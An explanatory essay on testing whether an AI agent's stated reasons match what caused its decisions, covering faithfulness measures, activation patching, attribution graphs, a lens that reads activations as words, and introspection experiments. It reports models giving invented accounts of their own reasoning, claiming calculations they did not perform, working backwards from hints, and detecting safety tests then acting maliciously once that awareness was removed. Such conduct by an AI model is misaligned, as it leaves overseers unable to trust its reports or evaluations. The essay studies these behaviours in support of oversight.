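The stated reason "The carrier had marked the parcel as lost" can score well or badly, depending on the measure. Two measures are common. Sufficiency is how far the probability of a decision falls when only the facts named in the reason remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those facts are removed. A good explanation has a small fall for sufficiency and a large one for comprehensiveness. Both measures were designed for deleting words from a text, but the shop can apply the same idea to its four refund rates.

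| Explanation | Fall when only the named facts remain | Fall without the named facts |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel was lost. | 5 points (100% to 95%) | 15 points (100% to 85%) |
| The customer made a threat. | 15 points (100% to 85%) | 5 points (100% to 95%) |
| Both | None | 90 points (100% to 10%) |

The agent's explanation scores well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, while the explanation that names both facts scores well on both measures. The choice isn't always this easy. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures, and a third based on predicting the size of the change, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

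Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of measure. In the United States, for example, lenders who turn down an applicant must give the principal reasons, and the law's aims help determine what counts as an accurate reason. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent had adequate grounds for this refund, sufficiency is a reasonable measure. If it wants to know whether the refund rule restrains the agent, it needs to check what the agent does when the parcel isn't lost, and by that test the agent's explanation looks much worse.

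### Correct predictions and inner causes

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these, which are based on outputs, can show only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not whether the explanations are faithful. A model could produce its decision and explanation by unrelated processes and still pass. When they applied several existing tests to the same 11 open models and the same tasks, the tests gave different results, which is a reason for caution about any single score.

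*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends such tests. If changing part of the input changes how likely each output is, the model depended on that part in reaching its answer in that context. An explanation can be right or wrong about that dependence.

This reply is convincing about the decision. The refund table shows that the carrier's report and the threat both affect what the agent does, whatever happens inside the model. But Parcalabescu and Frank are right that the table doesn't show where the explanation came from. The model may have drawn on whatever made it pay the refund, or it may equally have read the refund rule and the word "lost" in the context and written the obvious reason.

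The threat's absence from the explanation is just as ambiguous. Eftekharizadeh points out that when an explanation leaves out a known cause, the computation that produced the explanation may or may not have used that cause. The text would look the same either way, so more transcripts wouldn't show which had happened.

The shop doesn't need to know which is true to decide how to handle the next customer, because the refund rates already show that threats can get money out of the agent. It does need to know if it wants to rely on explanations it hasn't tested. A model that just writes down the obvious reason will be right only when that reason caused the decision, and the shop most needs an accurate explanation when something else did.

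## Comparing an explanation with the model's internal activity

Only someone who looks inside the model can find out how it used the carrier's report and the threat, and whether its explanation drew on that process. Interpretability is the study of what a model's activations represent and how they lead to its output. Activations aren't labeled, so a researcher has to propose a meaning for a group of them, change them, and check whether the output changes as it would if that meaning were correct.

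### Activation patching

Activation patching is the closest equivalent to changing a variable in a debugger. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If the shop's agent used an open-weight model, a programmer could trace the effect of the carrier's report in five steps.

1. Prepare two contexts without a threat that differ only in the carrier's status, "lost" in one and "delivered" in the other. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
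2. Run the model on the "lost" context and save its activations.
3. Run it on the "delivered" context, pause after layer 40, and replace the 8,192 numbers for the last token with the saved numbers from the same place.
4. Let the remaining layers run and measure how likely the model now is to issue the refund.
5. Repeat with other layers and other tokens.

In the invented results, the agent refunded 95% of lost parcels and 10% of delivered ones when there was no threat. If the patch raised the refund rate for delivered parcels to 78%, it would close 80% of the gap.

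```
share of gap closed = (patched - delivered) / (lost - delivered)
                    = (0.78 - 0.10) / (0.95 - 0.10)
                    = 0.80
```

Some patches are bound to work. Replacing the numbers for the status word before the first layer is the same as editing the word, and replacing the last token's numbers after the final layer copies the answer. The useful results come from patches between these two points, where a successful patch shows that information about the carrier's status at that point affected the model's decision.

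The patch doesn't show what the copied numbers represent, which might be the status itself or a decision to pay that the model had already reached. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may carry the same information by two routes, just as the agent had two sufficient reasons to pay.

### Attribution graphs

With patching, the programmer has to guess where to look. An attribution graph, which is a diagram of the internal steps between a prompt and an output, can suggest where. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

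Because a single activation usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, the researchers first trained a substitute for part of each layer that is easier to interpret. The substitute has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers named each feature after looking at the texts that activate it, so one that responds to mentions of Texas is called a "Texas" feature. For a given prompt, their software calculates how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer, and drops the weak connections.

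The graph has known gaps. It includes an error term that nobody can interpret wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the original model's. It also doesn't show what determines which earlier tokens the model takes information from.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

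A graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers had to test the graph's accuracy on the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it looks up the capital of whichever state those features represent.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal activity involves a simple sum. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The graph contained two parallel paths.

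| Path | Steps in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

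That is how schools teach addition, and every step is correct, so nothing in the transcript looks suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to calculate them by a separate process that nobody had described to it. The refund agent may have learned to explain refunds the same way.

The researchers also found the last-digit feature active in text that had nothing to do with arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number, which ends in 6, to the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, gives a year that ends in 5, and Claude predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

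This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path. The evidence that it never carries the 1 is weaker, because the graph is known to be incomplete and could be missing that step.

The same method can check a reasoning trace. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude was given a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and its written steps matched its internal activity, which included features for the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of that calculation in its internal activity. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

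### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in these successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that they chose the published examples from among these cases.

Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The refund agent's context in the earlier example is 2,000 tokens long, and many agents' contexts are much longer. The estimate applies to one method, but it is a reason to be sceptical of anyone who claims to have read the complete cause of an agent's decision from its activations. The researchers also warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety.

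Findings about one model may also not apply to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line ending in "habit". The 2025 paper reporting this result found such planning features in about half of the poems it studied. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen-3 models planned little when completing couplets, although they often rhymed successfully. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which re-tests the original result on open models, notes that the 2025 paper gives no figure for how strongly the researchers altered the features, which can make the result hard to repeat exactly.

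### Turning activations into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes a method called the Jacobian lens. The lens translates activations into a list of words without building a graph. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

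The researchers ran the model on 1,000 varied prompts. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would change the model's final activations at the same token and every later one. They averaged the results into a table of numbers, *J*. Anyone with access to the model can then read an activation from that layer with one formula.

```
word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × activation))
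```

Multiplying the activation by *J* gives an estimate of its effect on the model's final activations, and `norm` rescales the result. *W* is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for each token. `softmax` turns those scores into probabilities, as in the earlier example with "cat", "ball" and "car". The reading consists of the words with the highest probabilities.

Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on a single prompt. An activation might make the word "bank" more likely in one conversation only because of how that conversation is phrased. If it does so across a thousand prompts, it more plausibly represents something about banks.

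In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It output only the count, but the lens also produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other tests, the lens produced words showing that the model had registered a bug in code or an attempt to manipulate the model through search results. The article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can try the method.

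The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. The lens can also list only single tokens, so if the refund model's vocabulary splits "chargeback" into two tokens, it might miss the most important word in the customer's message. Gurnee and colleagues add that most of what a model represents lies outside the part the lens can read.

### Checking a reading

A list of words from a lens is itself an explanation, and it can mislead as easily as the agent's own. If "bank" appeared near the top of the list just before the refund, that would show that the model had represented something about banks. This would be expected, because the model had just read a message that mentions a bank, and it wouldn't show that the threat affected the payment.

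Researchers can find out by changing the activation. Each word on the list corresponds to a particular pattern of activations. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two words' patterns, left everything else in the activation unchanged, and checked whether the output changed to match. When they instead suppressed all the patterns that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly at more complex internal reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had detected the test. Removing those patterns sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

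The shop's programmer could test the reading of "bank" in the same way. The refund rate for delivered parcels is 85% with a threat and 10% without one. If removing the "bank" pattern brought the first rate down to nearly 10%, and removing an unrelated pattern of the same size did not, the result would support the reading.

A summary of the reading also needs checking. If another language model is given the words "lost", "late" and "refund", it might write, "The model issued the refund because the parcel was lost." The second model would have added the "because", since the list contains no information about causes.

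In one of the experiments, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the patterns the training had added mostly reversed the improvement. This suggests that a model can use some of the same activations to act and to describe what it is doing, but it doesn't show that a particular description is accurate.

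### Experiments with injected concepts

Researchers can test whether a model's statements about itself draw on its internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the statements change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that such a statement must meet.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it would require of the refund agent's explanation |
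|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct. | The carrier's report did help cause the refund. |
| Grounding | The description would change if the internal state were different. | The agent would give another reason if the threat alone had caused the refund. |
| Internality | The model didn't infer its state from its own earlier output. | The agent isn't just working out a likely reason from what it has written. |
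| Metacognitive representation | The model registers its state before or while describing it, instead of simply blurting out a word. | The agent has some internal record of having relied on the carrier's report. |

To get a pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Meanwhile, Lindsey added the pattern for dust to the activations in one layer, although nothing in the text mentioned dust.

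At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own answer. With no injection, the released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many, and models with no post-training had success rates no higher than their false-alarm rates.

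Opus 4.1's report of an injected concept is therefore much more informative than a denial. If half the trials contained an injection, a denial would lower the chance that a trial contained one from 50% to only 44%. Some denials contradicted themselves. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey's prompt also helped the model by explaining what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a concept and identified it correctly. The model might also write that the thought felt intense or out of place, but Lindsey had no way to check this.

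Another experiment is closer to asking an agent why it did something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model wrote that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the model's activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. That account was wrong, since Lindsey had chosen the word, so an explanation can draw on a model's internal state and still be wrong about how the action came about.

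### The case against introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such experiments don't yet establish introspection, which they say requires two things. A model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal information that nobody could get from the input alone. It must also perform second-order computation, meaning that it represents something about its own internal states, such as "my answer was a guess".

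They first examined tests in which a model has to predict labels that researchers calculated from its own activations. In one, the model read short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the model or better, so the model's success may not have reflected self-knowledge. When they removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. This resembles the finding that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour only slightly better than another model's explanations do.

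Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the input doesn't mention the injected concept. Singh and colleagues object that the model may have detected only that something was unusual. In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual exactly when they had been altered, so a model that detected only something unusual would give the same answers as one that detected the alteration. They therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and the activations were left unaltered. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases.

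The result shows that Lindsey's design can't distinguish between the two explanations. It doesn't show which one is right for Claude, because the critics had no access to the activations of the Claude models Lindsey studied.

Their second condition is hard for any experiment of this kind to meet. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold, they point out, could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. To rule out something similar in a language model, researchers have to find the parts of the model that produce the report.

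### The parts of a model behind its reports

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for those parts in three small open-weight models. Each prompt listed ten labeled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own answer as a clue. Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

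| Model | Correct position after an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

The percentages are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results varied greatly with the labels. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in random order, Llama gave a false alarm in 87% of the trials without an injection. The researchers also used only concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials, so the scores would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

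They then used activation patching on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They found a group of 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, that influenced whether the model reported an injection at all. Replacing these heads' output with their output from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When the researchers redirected those heads to a different word, the model most often named that word instead.

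This explains what caused a self-report, which neither the transcripts nor Lindsey's success rates could do. Zou and colleagues consider the ability a form of introspection because the report depends on an internal change that the text doesn't reveal. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence that the model represents the change as a change to itself. Their disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean. Under either definition, the model is answering a question about where someone disturbed it.

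In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences in a prompt and tested whether the model could identify which one. They found that this question may be easier than it seems. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, a simple classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt identified the sentence 98.3% of the time. The model itself was right 11.1% of the time at that stage, which is chance, and 89.6% of the time by the end of training.

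Even when the model's weights were still random, the classifier found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. The disturbance therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model can learn to report it without a general ability to inspect its own computation. The result is also a reason for caution with any decoder, because a decoder can extract information from activations even when the model does not use that information in its answer.

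The model's success also depended on which layer the researchers altered. It scored 89.6% when they altered layer 0 but only 37.7% when they altered layer 6.

### From injected concepts to ordinary decisions

An injected concept is a single, artificial disturbance, and the experimenter usually tells the model to look for it. In an ordinary refund, the carrier's report, the threat, the price and the shop's rule all produce normal activations, and the model would have to identify which of them affected a decision it has already made. A model that could detect every injection might still be unable to do that. Lindsey's results show that self-reports can sometimes draw on internal state, so it would be wrong to dismiss all of them as invention, but the results are not evidence that the agent's explanation of the refund drew on its internal state.

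*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) examines something closer to an ordinary decision. The researchers trained a model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in five ways, including noise and price. The researchers assigned a random weight to each of the five and trained the model only on the resulting choices. Later, in a separate conversation, they asked the model what the weights were. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work them out from common sense.

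After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences (1 would be a perfect match). The weights it reported had a correlation of about 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.92 for its choices and 0.83 for its reports. The model therefore learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them accurately. Among the Qwen3 models in the study, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately when the researchers trained all of its layers.

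The researchers then tried to identify accurate reporters without reading their reports. They measured how much each trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports, then scored how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. Across 32 pairs of models, the average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

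The shop would want this kind of evidence because it tests whether an explanation and a decision share a cause. But the researchers had trained both groups of models for a narrow task with a known answer, and they compared clearly accurate models with clearly inaccurate ones. Nobody has established what a similarity of 0.2 would mean in a commercial agent. The test also applies to a model's reports about a whole task, so an employee couldn't use it to check whether the explanation of a particular refund was true.

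### What to ask a provider

Only a hosted model's developer, or researchers working with an open-weight model, can use these methods. A shop that uses a hosted model could study an open one instead, but the results on rhyming show that assuming the two work alike would be risky.

No published method can reliably identify the internal cause of one refund, so the shop would do better to ask instead for information that the provider could realistically give.

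- How often did this version of the model mention planted hints that had changed its answers, and on what kinds of task?
- Will the provider keep this version available, so that the shop can re-run old decisions and change the facts?
- Will the provider notify the shop when the model answers without its earlier reasoning or tool results?
- If the provider has studied the model's internal activity on similar decisions, what did it change in the activations, what happened to the output, and how often did the method find nothing useful?

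The last question matters most if a provider offers a readable account of what its model was "thinking". Unless someone had tested that account by changing the model's activations, the shop would have no more reason to believe it than to believe the agent's statement about the lost parcel.
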